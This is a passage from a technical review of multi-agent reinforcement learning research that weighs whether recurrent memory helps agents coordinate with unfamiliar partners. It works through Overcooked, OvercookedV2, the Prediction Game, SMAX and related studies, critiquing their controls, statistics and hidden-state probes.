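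All the Overcooked agents in this study had a GRU, so memory did not keep the plain self-play agents from failing with unfamiliar partners. The scores in this study can't be compared directly with those of Gessler and colleagues, because the two studies used different programs and training settings. The researchers also used the scores to choose the penalty strength and the number of blocked states separately for each layout, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

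The results fit the state-coverage explanation. Helpers that take detours lead the main agent into states that self-play would not reach, and plots of the cooks' movements show that these detours cover much of the variation between separate self-play runs. The last column suggests that the kind of variety matters. Random moves also produce unusual states, but in Counter Circuit they gained only six points over plain self-play. A few stray steps probably change the state of the kitchen much less than a partner who consistently takes another route.

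But state blocking can't confirm the explanation, because a new kind of partner changes both the states the agent meets and the behaviour it has to respond to. The helper avoids the same states for a whole episode, so its blocked states are a hidden partner type, as defined earlier, and a recurrent agent could learn to infer them. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes its agents as flexibly adapting their conventions, but it doesn't include a memoryless version for Overcooked or a test of state augmentation. In a trial with 40 people, teams averaged 2.9 deliveries per one-minute game with the state-blocking agents and 1.2 with plain self-play agents. Either better coverage of states or better inference about the partner could have produced that difference.

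A second game in the same study separates unfamiliar situations from unfamiliar partners more clearly. Four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and earn most when they stand on four different goals. Who takes which goal is a matter of convention, and self-play agents scored 990 points with their own group but 77 with strangers. State-blocking agents, whose networks had no recurrent layer in this game, scored 957 with strangers. Agents can see each other's positions, so one can notice that another is heading for its goal and choose a different one. Memoryless agents can therefore resolve even a real clash of conventions if it is visible in the current frame.

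### How much of the Overcooked failure needs no memory

The feedforward agents' scores allow a rough estimate. In the three kitchens with a substantial gap, the standard agents scored a total of 283 fewer points in cross-play than in self-play. State augmentation raised their cross-play scores by 238 points, or 84% of that loss. The total gap between self-play and cross-play shrank by only 57%, from 283 to 123 points, because augmentation also raised self-play scores. The 84% figure is therefore the fairer measure of how much scores with unfamiliar partners improved.

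None of these agents could remember anything about a partner beyond what the state of the kitchen showed. The 238 points therefore reflect a lack of robustness that agents can gain without memory. Memory could have added at most the other 45 points if the aim is only to raise cross-play scores to the standard agents' self-play scores, and further practice or a better choice of training states might recover some of those as well. The estimate may somewhat overstate the effect of state coverage because the practice states came from the test partners.

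It also applies only to competent partners from separate runs of one training method. Gessler and colleagues note that generalisation is harder when partners vary more in skill and strategy. An agent may need memory to play well with a partner who has left the keyboard or is slow at a particular job, but not with another self-play agent.

### Layouts that need an agreement during play

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game was a poor test of coordination with strangers, and they designed OvercookedV2 so that better state coverage would not be enough. Each cook sees only two cells in every direction and starts in a random place. In the new layouts, the team must make one of two dishes, and only one cook has access to the sign that shows which. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a team that ignores the sign and alternates between the dishes would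 average zero.

There are three kinds of layout, each in two versions. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can take a small penalty to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. Self-play agents have an incentive to avoid the penalty by inventing a private signal, such as an ingredient on the middle counter. In Demo Cook, the informed cook can reveal the dish through the ingredients it handles.

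In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the informed cook has no button or obvious demonstration to rely on, so it has to use a signal with no built-in meaning. The team is told only when a delivery is correct. A simplified calculation shows why no fixed reading of the signals can work. Suppose there are two signals and two dishes, and the team makes ten deliveries, gaining 20 points for each correct one and losing 20 for each wrong one. A cook that never changes its interpretation will score 200 with the half of all strangers it matches and lose 200 with the rest, for an average of zero. A cook that reverses its interpretation after a failed first delivery averages zero on that delivery and earns 180 on the other nine, and to do this it has to remember only whether its first interpretation was right.

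This works only if the informed cook keeps its signals unchanged. If both players reversed after a failure, they would stay mismatched, like the two players in the lever game who copied each other. The players therefore still need to agree on who adapts, although their different roles suggest it should be the informed cook's partner.

Gessler and colleagues tested four methods on these layouts: self-play, state augmentation, Other-Play and fictitious co-play. Fictitious co-play is a form of population training in which one agent learns to play with eight self-play agents and earlier versions of them. All the agents had a GRU whose hidden state was reset after every episode. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

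| Layout | Self-play | State-augmented | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
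| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

With unfamiliar partners, the self-play agents scored below zero in four of the six layouts, worse than a team that delivers nothing, because they delivered more wrong dishes than right ones. In the layouts where partners must reach an agreement during play, the best cross-play averages were 6 and 23 points, barely one delivery.

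State coverage still accounts for part of the failure in Demo Cook Simple, where augmentation recovered 76 of the 136 points that self-play agents lost with strangers. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, LSTM agents received images centred on themselves instead of a map with fixed coordinates. With these images, Other-Play scored 116.8 in cross-play, up from 47 with the fixed map, and plain self-play scored 104.2. Agents with the fixed map had formed extra conventions about particular places in the kitchen, and relabelling the ingredients did not disrupt those conventions. The study did not test the Test-Time layouts, so how agents see the kitchen could also contribute to the low scores there.

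These results do not show that a recurrent network cannot form an agreement during play. As in Hanabi, self-play gives agents no reason to learn a new partner's signals, and augmentation does not change this. Other-Play agents can apparently still settle on private signals based on location. Fictitious co-play exposes an agent to partners with different signals, which gives it a reason to infer which ones a partner is using. However, its cross-play test pairs two agents that both learned to follow partners whose weights were frozen. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the agents were not trained for such a pairing, and that a larger population might have helped.

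Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, gave agents much more history. They trained transformers, which can look back over a long record of play, on data from games with 80 partners, and tested them with hand-written partners whose behaviour never changed. The record carried over from one episode to the next, so the agents had many chances to learn what a partner's actions meant. Their scores did not rise as the record grew. In Test-Time Wide, the two main methods averaged −7.9 and −15.9, while an agent that moved at random scored 0.0. Replacing one method's transformer with a GRU changed its score only from −7.9 to −6.5.

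The result for Test-Time Simple is harder to interpret. Both methods averaged 12.5 and the random agent 12.4, because the score depended almost entirely on the partner. The most capable type of partner earned 40 points with any of the three agents, and the two least capable earned nothing. Even an agent that had identified its partner exactly might not have scored higher. The test partners were also of a different kind from the training partners, which had all learned by reinforcement learning. The agents may therefore have failed to recognise behaviour they had never seen, rather than failed to use their memory.

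## Recurrent and memoryless agents compared on the same tasks

Jing and colleagues replaced a transformer with a GRU, which changed the kind of memory the agent had but did not remove it. To show that memory caused a result, researchers have to train a version of the agent without memory and keep everything else the same, including the game, the partners, and the amount of training and tuning. Otherwise, a good score with unfamiliar partners may come from a cautious policy that suits most partners, from training in varied situations, or from effects of a partner's past actions that are still visible in the game.

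Replacing a recurrent network with a memoryless one changes more than memory. A GRU layer with 128 inputs and 128 units has about six times as many weights as an ordinary layer of that size, so a recurrent agent could score higher just because its network is larger. It could also score lower because recurrent networks are harder to train. A recurrent network can learn to ignore the past and act like a memoryless one, so a lower score suggests a problem with training rather than a disadvantage of memory itself. A strict control would keep the recurrent network but clear its hidden state at every step, in both training and testing. The studies below use a separate memoryless network instead.

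If the recurrent and memoryless agents play only with the partners they trained with, the difference between their scores measures how much memory helps in the game overall, but not how much it contributes to robustness with unfamiliar partners.

### The Prediction Game

In the Prediction Game, the test mentioned at the start, Tessera and colleagues rewarded four agents for predicting one another's actions. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours but not those of the fourth agent. At every step, it chooses an action and predicts what the other three are choosing at the same time.

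The experiment used four kinds of agent: a recurrent agent with a GRU, a memoryless agent, and a "blind" version of each that received no observations, not even its own past actions. A blind memoryless agent has the same input at every step, so it can only repeat one action or choose using the same fixed action probabilities. A blind recurrent agent can also vary its choices over time, because its hidden state changes from step to step and can serve as a clock. All four learned by independent PPO, in which each agent trains its own network.

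The table gives average scores, with confidence intervals in brackets, before and after Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four trained agents with fixed programs.

| Agent | With training partners | With two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 (9.92–10.03) | 4.80 (4.41–5.20) |
| Memoryless | 9.59 (9.55–9.63) | 4.04 (3.26–4.81) |
| Blind recurrent | 8.94 (8.91–8.97) | 4.57 (4.18–4.95) |
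| Blind memoryless | 9.23 (9.12–9.34) | 4.62 (4.25–4.99) |

With their training partners, the blind memoryless agents, which had no information about what the others were doing, earned 93% of the recurrent agents' score. Each network could store the group's settled patterns in its weights. Memory raised scores by 0.38 points for agents that could see and lowered them by 0.29 points for blind agents.

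#### Measuring dependence on observations and memory

Tessera and colleagues checked this explanation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. Suppose an agent sees one of two equally common signals and can go left or right. If it always goes left after one signal and right after the other, the mutual information between signal and action is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If it follows that rule only three times out of four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. If it goes left every time, the mutual information is zero.

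In the Prediction Game, the highest possible mutual information was 8, which fits four choices (one action and three predictions) with four options each, at two bits per choice. The measured values were low, both between observations and actions and between hidden states and actions. This agrees with the blind agents' scores, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because mutual information can't exceed the variation in the actions. An agent that repeats one move gets a value of zero even if its network would react to a surprise. The hidden state also contains the current observation, so a high value for hidden states would not have shown that the agent was using the past.

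#### What happened with the replacements

In the replacement test, which gave the agents unexpected new partners, scores roughly halved for every kind of agent. The recurrent agents scored only about 0.2 points higher than the blind agents, which could not observe anything about the new partners, and all four confidence intervals overlap. The recurrent agents' hidden state gave them no clear advantage with the replacements.

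A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each remaining agent still predicted its one familiar partner perfectly and guessed at random among four options for each of the two programs. It would be right (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 of the time, or 50%. If the score counts each prediction equally, it would earn about 5 points, slightly more than any of the agents did.

### Partners that start at a random point in a cycle

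In a second experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch alongside two of these programs. Each program repeats an action for a few steps and then moves on to the next. With four possible actions, numbered 0 to 3, partner i plays

a(t) = (i + ⌊t/k⌋ + φ) mod 4

at step t. The number k says how many steps the partner spends on each action, ⌊t/k⌋ is t/k rounded down, and "mod 4" makes the sequence return to 0 after 3. The offset φ is a whole number from 0 to k − 1, which the program draws at random for each episode.

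In one example from the study, partner 0 has k = 3 and φ = 1, so it plays

1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, …

No agent can predict the first action with certainty. After that, a memoryless agent that has just seen a 1 can't tell whether it was the first, second or third in the run. Its best prediction is that the partner will repeat the action, which is right for 8 of the next 11 actions and wrong at every change. An agent that remembers how many times the action has already occurred can predict all 11 correctly. With φ = 2, the partner would start 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, so an agent that had memorized the first sequence would be wrong throughout.

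The recurrent agents learned to predict these partners well. The memoryless agents did worse, as the example suggests, and the blind agents failed. Measured dependence on both observations and hidden states rose. The networks and the learning algorithm were the same as before, so Tessera and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the task rather than the recurrent network.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a useful memory of a partner's behaviour. However, it does not test the agents with unfamiliar partners, because they had trained with partners that followed the same kind of cycle, although the starting point varied between episodes. An agent that had learned to expect a change after every third step might do badly with a partner that changed after every fifth.

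Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in repeated rock-paper-scissors, a competitive game, with opponents that differed far more. Each opponent had its own fixed probabilities for the three moves, drawn at random for every episode. Each move is equally likely to be an opponent's favourite, so any policy that ignores the opponent's past moves earns zero on average. A hand-written policy that counts those moves and counters the most frequent one earns more, and a GRU reached the same level within hundreds of training episodes. The whole gain must come from memory, because a larger or better-trained memoryless network would still average zero. But the opponents were so simple that an agent could learn everything relevant about one by counting its moves.

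### Hanabi, MABrax and SMAX

Neither of these games is a standard benchmark for cooperation, so Tessera and colleagues also trained recurrent and memoryless agents on three existing benchmarks and tested them with their training partners.

In two-player Hanabi, recurrent and memoryless agents scored almost the same after ten billion steps of training. The observation listed the entire discard pile, so the agents had little need to remember earlier cards, and in self-play they had no reason to identify their partner. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the game does not adequately test memory-based reasoning about others. Their conclusion is fair for this training set-up, but it does not apply to an agent whose partners use different hinting conventions.

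In MABrax, several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body and try to move it forward. Each agent sees the angles and speeds of its own joints and those of its immediate neighbours. Memoryless agents did better than recurrent ones across five tasks, probably because the current angles and speeds determine the best force to apply. Unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Tessera and colleagues searched 32 learning rates separately for each kind of agent on each task.

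The result was the opposite in SMAX, a fast research version of combat in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controls one unit in a team and sees only part of the battle. On a map with five units per team and random starting positions, recurrent agents outperformed memoryless ones by a large margin. In this case, however, the two kinds of agent were trained with different settings. The memoryless agents went over each batch of experience four times and the recurrent ones twice, and the limit on how far each update could change the policy also differed.

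#### What a unit might need to remember

Even if the advantage in SMAX comes entirely from memory, it may have nothing to do with modelling partners. A unit that remembers where an enemy was heading when it moved out of view can prepare for it. It may also help to remember how badly damaged the enemy was, or which part of the map the team has searched. A player would need to keep track of such facts whoever its teammates were.

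Memory might also help a unit follow its teammates. If a teammate disappears behind the enemy line, its last known position suggests where an attack will come from. But this concerns only what a familiar teammate is doing now. All the units trained together and stayed together for the test, so their weights could hold everything about each other's habits, as in the first Prediction Game experiment. To find out whether memory helps a unit identify a new teammate, researchers would have to bring in units from other training runs and see whether the recurrent agents' lead grew or shrank.

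### The comparison in 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 37 scenarios. A Dec-POMDP is a team problem in which each agent acts on its own partial view. The researchers used independent PPO and, except in the original Overcooked, also a variant called MAPPO. In MAPPO, the network that evaluates the agents' progress during training has access to the whole situation. They ran each set-up with ten random seeds.

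Memory counted as beneficial if recurrent agents reliably scored higher than memoryless ones in matched runs, and if the hidden state also carried information about the agent's actions beyond what the current observation gave. The second condition is needed because a hidden state always includes information about the current observation. The last column shows the range of median differences across the scenarios, and positive numbers favour the recurrent agents. The scale depends on the game, so the sizes are comparable only within a row.

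| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory beneficial | Recurrent minus memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 2.5 to 14.8 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 0.17 to 1.24 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 0.21 to 0.46 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | −1,028 to 452 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | −220 to 0 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | −61 to 31 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. In SMAX, the recurrent agents kept their lead on all 12 maps, including the five-unit map, where recurrent and memoryless agents now had the same settings for the number of passes and the size of updates. The earlier difference in those settings therefore can't be the main reason for their lead.

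The MABrax result was less stable. When the agents trained for ten times as many steps, the recurrent agents had the higher median in three of the five tasks, although only one of these leads was reliable. The memoryless agents' earlier advantage may have come partly from learning faster.

The particle environments are small games in which dots move around a plane. In Speaker-Listener, a stationary agent sees the goal and sends short messages to another agent that has to reach it. In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages. The hidden state added most to the prediction of an agent's actions in Simple Spread, and Tessera and colleagues suggest that agents use each other's movements to avoid choosing the same landmark. This is close to inferring a partner's intentions, but the agents already know their partners.

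The comparison in these small games was not perfectly matched either. Both kinds of agent trained for the same total number of steps, but the memoryless MAPPO agents ran 128 games in parallel while the recurrent ones ran 16. The memoryless agents therefore collected experience in an eighth as many rounds and had fewer chances to update their policies, which could account for part of the difference.

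#### No advantage in Overcooked

Memory gave no reliable benefit in any of the 16 Overcooked layouts. This fits the theory for the five layouts of the original game, where the agents saw the whole kitchen and always had the same partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, the recurrent agents scored 220 points less than the memoryless agents, the equivalent of 11 soups. They could have matched that score by ignoring the past, so the shortfall must have come from a problem in training. The statistical test was only for an advantage from memory, so it doesn't show whether such deficits are reliable.

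The lack of a benefit is more surprising in OvercookedV2, especially in the six layouts that hide the recipe from one cook. In one of these, Demo Cook Simple, the recurrent agents scored 61 points lower than the memoryless ones. Perhaps the memoryless cook could infer the recipe from ingredients that stayed in view, or perhaps the recurrent agents needed longer training. Comparing scores cannot show whether a task doesn't require memory or the agents failed to learn to use it. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility for Hanabi, writing that their algorithms "fail to meaningfully exploit recurrent architectures".

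#### Using history without gaining from it

Tessera and colleagues found that in all 37 scenarios, past observations or hidden states helped predict an agent's actions beyond what the current observation could explain. Since memory raised scores in only 16 scenarios, they conclude that agents often track information that doesn't benefit them. Finding partner information in an agent's hidden state therefore doesn't show that the information improves its play.

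The figure of 37 is probably too high, however. On one SMAX map, the measure was 0.07 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for memoryless agents and 0.05 for a group of recurrent agents. The true value for memoryless agents must be zero, because their actions cannot depend on history once the current observation is known. Tessera and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased in small samples, and they compare each value with one from shuffled data, but this evidently doesn't remove all of the bias.

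They also measured whether one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history reveals. It did in 8 of the 12 SMAX maps, although memory raised scores in all 12, so they treat hidden facts about the environment and hidden information held by teammates as separate sources of difficulty. This supports the idea that agents in SMAX use memory for more than following teammates. But the measure can't show how much agents model their partners, because it leaves out whatever an agent has already learned about its teammate by watching.

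In all 37 comparisons, agents played with the partners they had trained with. The next section describes how Mon-Williams and colleagues compared recurrent and memoryless agents playing Overcooked with partners of varying ability.

### A hidden goal in place of a hidden type

In an older experiment, recurrent agents had a stronger reason to watch their partner, but memory still did not help. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied autotelic agents, which choose their own goals. Two agents move around a room with six landmarks. Some goals require reaching one particular landmark, which an agent can do alone. Others require reaching two, so the agents have to split up. In training, each agent picks a goal at random without seeing its partner's choice, while in evaluation both receive the same goal.

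The partner's goal is hidden and stays the same for an episode, much like a partner type. An agent sees where its partner is but not which way it is moving, so it needs at least one earlier position to work out the direction. Nisioti and colleagues expected a recurrent policy to let the agent do this and help it adapt.

Recurrent agents trained with goals chosen independently of their partners' did as badly during training as memoryless agents, and did worst of all the methods compared in evaluation. The memoryless agents trained this way averaged 0.83 in evaluation, compared with 0.92 for memoryless agents that had always received the same goal as their partner in training.

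The main difficulty seems to have been the training episodes. There are 15 possible pairs of landmarks, and if each agent chooses a pair, the two pairs have no landmark in common 40% of the time. The agents then can't satisfy both goals, however well they understand each other. In another version of the experiment, Nisioti and colleagues told each agent its partner's goal. The agents learned to recognise incompatible goals but scored no better than before. Inferring the goal from memory would have given them the same information later and less reliably, so the recurrent agents' low score is weak evidence that they could not infer it.

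Memory could still have helped agents decide who goes to which landmark, since knowing the goal does not settle this. Agents that had trained with shared goals mostly decided by habit. When a goal involved two landmarks, an agent went to its preferred one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for agents that had chosen their goals independently. This habit works without memory as long as the agent is playing with its training partner.

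Recurrent agents trained with shared goals reached the maximum reward, so the network could learn the task. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that recurrent policies may be more sensitive to the noise from impossible episodes, and that further tuning, such as a larger network, might have improved the result. They used the same settings for all their methods. They found that batch size mattered most, and chose it by testing agents with shared goals.

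## What recurrent agents store about a partner, and partners that change mid-game

In most of the comparisons above, the partner never varied, so an agent had little to learn about it. Mon-Williams and colleagues built a version of Overcooked in which partners vary and the agent can act on those differences. They compared the scores of several kinds of agent, then examined the recurrent agents' hidden states for information about the partner's abilities.

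### Partners with different strengths

The partner in this game can do two subtasks, putting ingredients in a pot and serving the soup. It has a cooldown for each, which is the number of steps it must wait between actions. A partner with cooldowns of 1 and 9 acts on every second step while it prepares ingredients, but only on every tenth step while it serves. The agent's cooldown is always 2. The agent can also set which subtask the partner works on, an action that ordinary Overcooked does not offer.

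A simplified calculation shows how much this instruction can matter. Suppose that each subtask takes ten actions per soup and that cooking time is negligible. If the partner above prepares and the agent serves, the partner needs 20 steps per soup and the agent needs 30, so the pair finishes a soup every 30 steps, or about 13 in a 400-step episode. If they swap jobs, the partner needs 100 steps per soup and the pair makes four soups per episode. If half of all partners had the opposite strengths, an agent that always gave the same instruction would average between eight and nine soups per episode.

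The agent's own speed matters too. With no cooldown, it could do both subtasks alone in 20 steps per soup, and even a well-placed partner would add little. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that faster agents learned to ignore the partner, while slower ones struggled to learn the game at all, so they chose a cooldown of 2 to avoid both problems. Their results therefore come from conditions chosen to make knowledge of the partner useful, and a small change to those conditions removed the effect.

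All the partners used the same two feedforward networks, one for each subtask, and differed only in their cooldowns. The agent's network was a GRU with 128 hidden units, trained with PPO on the reward for delivered soups. For the first 5 million of 15 million training steps, it also received a shrinking bonus for filling pots and starting to cook. Episodes began from random states in both training and testing, so unfamiliar kitchen situations are less likely to explain the results than in many earlier Overcooked studies.

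### Scores with new partners

The main agent trained with partners whose two cooldowns came independently from the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The test partners' cooldowns came from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with a memoryless agent and with a GRU agent that trained with only one partner. Across five small layouts, the main agent, which had both memory and varied training partners, earned the highest average reward.

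The faster a test partner was at one subtask relative to the other, the more time the agent also had it spend on that subtask, and this correlation was stronger than for the other two agents. The correlation is better evidence of adaptation than the score. An agent trained with one partner could score badly with others just because its routine was too narrow, but an agent that instructs partners according to their strengths must be responding to something about them.

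This is consistent with Tessera and colleagues' finding that memory did not reliably help in Overcooked, because their agents had no differences between partners to detect and no way to assign work.

The test partners were new only in a limited sense. The cooldowns 2 and 3 appear in both the training and test sets, so four of the 25 possible test combinations could also occur in training. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe 24 test partners as unseen, but only 21 combinations are new. Most of those 21 require some generalisation because they include a cooldown of 0 or 10, both outside the training range. But no test partner followed a different convention or used a different cooking method, so the agent only had to recognise new speeds of a familiar partner.

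Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained each kind of agent five times per layout and kept the run with the highest return at the end of training. They did this for all the agents they compared on score, so it does not obviously favour the main agent. But the results only show what a good run can achieve, so we can't tell from them how often training produces an agent that adapts.

### Reading a partner's speed from the hidden state

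A hidden state of 128 numbers does not come with labels. To find out whether it contains the partner's speed, Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained after the agent's own training has finished. The probe computes

scores = W h̄ₜ + c,

where h̄ₜ is the average of the agent's hidden states up to step t, and W and c are weights that the probe learns from examples. There is one score for each possible speed, and the probe's answer is the speed with the highest score. If a probe this simple succeeds on episodes it has not seen, the information must be present in a form that needs little further processing.

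The researchers recorded the agents with 46 partners on each layout, for 20 episodes per partner. They trained the probes on 16 of each partner's episodes and tested them on the other four, with separate probes for the two subtasks and for different values of t. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on random numbers.

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than this baseline, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner. Accuracy then rose during the episode. It was highest for the agent that had trained with many partners, lower for the agent that had trained with one, and lowest for a third GRU agent, which had trained with many partners but could not choose their subtask.

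#### Why the agent without influence stored least

The theory predicts the low accuracy for the agent without influence, since knowing that a partner serves slowly does little to help an agent that cannot move that partner to the onions. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this result as evidence that partner modelling emerges only under the right pressure.

It is harder to explain why this agent's hidden states held less information about the partner than those of an agent trained with only one partner. Perhaps an agent that gives instructions has to track its partner's progress to time them, even when the partner's speed never changes. An agent without influence may instead learn to ignore differences between partners that it can't change.

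The comparison is not quite even, though. For the agent without influence, the researchers switched the partner from one subtask to the other halfway through, so that the agent could observe both. If they did this within each episode, the agent had no evidence about the partner's second speed until the midpoint. Some of the low probe accuracy could then be due to this missing evidence rather than a failure to store it.

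This agent may also be the closest of the three to a player of ordinary Overcooked, where players cannot assign work to their partners. A player can still influence its partner indirectly, for instance by leaving a soup for it to collect, but no one has tested whether that is enough to produce the same stored information.

#### What the probe accuracy can show

The probes use the hidden state averaged over many steps, but the agent acts only on its current hidden state, so a very short memory could look like a long one. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 if the partner acted on the last step and 0 otherwise. This entry would average 0.5 with a partner whose cooldown is 1, and 0.1 with one whose cooldown is 9. A probe could predict the partner's speed almost perfectly from this average, even though the agent never remembers more than one step. The probe's accuracy would also rise during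 the episode, because an average over more steps is less noisy.

An effect like this may explain why the probes beat the baseline for all three agents, including the two with little reason to track a partner's speed. A baseline of random numbers can't show this effect. An untrained GRU that receives the same observations would be a better baseline, since Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks carry a good deal of information about the past.

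The averaging does not easily explain why accuracy was highest for the agent that could use the information, because all three agents had a GRU and the researchers probed them in the same way. But the agents behaved differently, and an agent that tries its partner at both subtasks will see more evidence about both speeds. Probes trained on the hidden state at single steps, with all the agents watching the same recorded games, would separate what an agent stores from what it sees.

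The probe result is also limited because each partner appeared in both the training and test episodes, so the probes were tested only on new episodes with familiar partners. To show that the agent represents speed on a general scale, a probe would have to work on combinations of speeds missing from the probe's training data.

### Partners whose strengths reverse

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether an agent could revise what it had learned about a partner. Each test episode lasted 600 steps. For the first 300, the partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. At step 300, the researchers replaced it with a partner that had the opposite strengths, without resetting the kitchen or the agent's hidden state.

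In all three layouts tested, the rate of soup production rose at first, fell after the switch, then rose again. The agent also changed its instructions. On average, its partner spent most of the first half on ingredients and most of the second half on serving. The researchers used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the average hidden state from each half. The second-half averages lay close to those from ordinary episodes with a partner that was fast at serving throughout.

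In half of the agent's training episodes, the partner also changed once, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. The result therefore shows that a recurrent agent can learn to handle a change of partner when training rewards it for doing so, but not that an agent trained only with constant partners would detect a change. As in the lever game, policies that do equally well with constant partners can react to a switch in opposite ways. The missing comparison is an agent trained without switches and then tested with one.

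The agent could also learn from the training schedule roughly when to expect a change. By step 300, a quarter of training episodes had already contained one, and another quarter still had one to come. An agent that had seen no change by then should therefore put the chance of a later one at 0.25/0.75, or one in three. No changes occurred after step 420, and no episode contained two. The agent therefore never trained with a partner who slows down at step 500, or one who improves and then tires.

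Mon-Williams and colleagues calculated the production rate at each step from the 25 steps on either side. This smooths the curves, so they can't show exactly how quickly the agent reacted. A quick reaction would not be surprising, because this kind of change is easy to detect. If a partner has been acting on every second step and now waits nine steps between actions, the agent can detect the change within one pause, unless something else is delaying the partner.

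An agent could recover in much the same way by following a very simple rule, such as giving its partner the other subtask whenever the partner had done nothing for five steps. Such an agent would move a slow server to the onions and respond correctly to the switch, but it would need only a short counter, with no lasting estimate of either speed. Testing with partners that are slow at both subtasks would distinguish the two explanations. With cooldowns of 7 and 9, an agent using the counting rule would keep moving the partner back and forth, whereas an agent that had compared the two speeds would leave it at the slightly faster job.

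### An agent that cannot see its partner

The third experiment removed most of the agent's observations. A "blind" agent received only its own position, the direction it was facing and the object it was holding. Its partners all worked on the ingredients but differed in how often they acted at random. The six test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

A blind agent can still learn something about its partner from the results of its own actions. When it interacts with a pot while holding an empty dish, the dish fills only if a soup is ready. After several failures, it can infer that nobody is filling the pot and fetch the onions itself.

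Blind agents with a GRU delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode when trained with varied partners and 5.8 when trained with a single partner. Blind agents without memory delivered 1.08. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents can form a model of their partner even without seeing it.

The memoryless agent's score is weak support for this conclusion, because an agent that can't see the pots needs memory to keep track of how many onions it has put in and how long ago it started a soup. Without memory, it would do badly with any partner, even one it knew perfectly.

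The comparison with the single-partner agent is fairer, since both had a memory. But the agent trained with varied partners might have learned one policy that works with everyone, such as doing all the work itself. Half of the test partners were nearly useless, so this policy would beat one that relied on the partner for onions. If the single-partner agent had delivered nothing with the three erratic partners, its overall average of 5.8 soups would mean an average of 11.6 with the three competent ones, which is higher than the other agent's overall average. A single average over six partners can't show whether the better agent changed its behaviour between partners.

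The experiment qualifies the claim about influence. The partner had only one job, so the agent had no subtask to assign. If the blind agent did adapt, an agent does not strictly need the ability to direct its partner, only some choice that should depend on the partner, such as whether to fetch onions itself.

### Whether the agent uses what it stores

A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) gives an early example from a game in which agents have to cover different spots on a plane. A linear decoder could recover the other agents' goals from each agent's hidden layers. Yet when the researchers replaced some agents with ones that had fixed goals, the trained agents generalised poorly. Each had developed preferences for particular spots during training, and decodable information about the new agents'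 goals was not enough to overcome those preferences.

To test whether an agent uses the information it stores about a partner, researchers have to change that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. With Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents, they could pause an episode in which the partner was fast at preparing ingredients and replace the agent's hidden state with one recorded in the same kitchen position with a partner who was fast at serving. If the agent then told its partner to serve, although nothing in the kitchen had changed, its instructions would have to depend on the hidden state. Swapping hidden states between two episodes with equally fast partners would provide a control. A more precise test would change the hidden state only along the direction that the probe uses to decode the partner's speed.

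*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, warns that one altered action in a game with several players changes everything that follows. Researchers running tests of this kind therefore need to let play continue after the change, instead of checking only the agent's next choice.

Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the hidden state. They suggest a related experiment for future work, in which an agent begins its second episode with a partner using the hidden state from the end of their first. If it did better than an agent that started afresh, this would show that the stored information was useful and could carry over to a new game. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether what a recurrent agent stores affects what it does in a cooperative game, so the published evidence for that link is correlational.

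#### A test on a network that predicts agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, ran this kind of test on a simpler system. They trained transformers to predict the joint behaviour of two interacting agents. Each agent was a small random machine with a hidden internal state, and each took the other's actions as input. The best possible predictor keeps a belief about the internal state of each machine and updates it by Bayes' rule.

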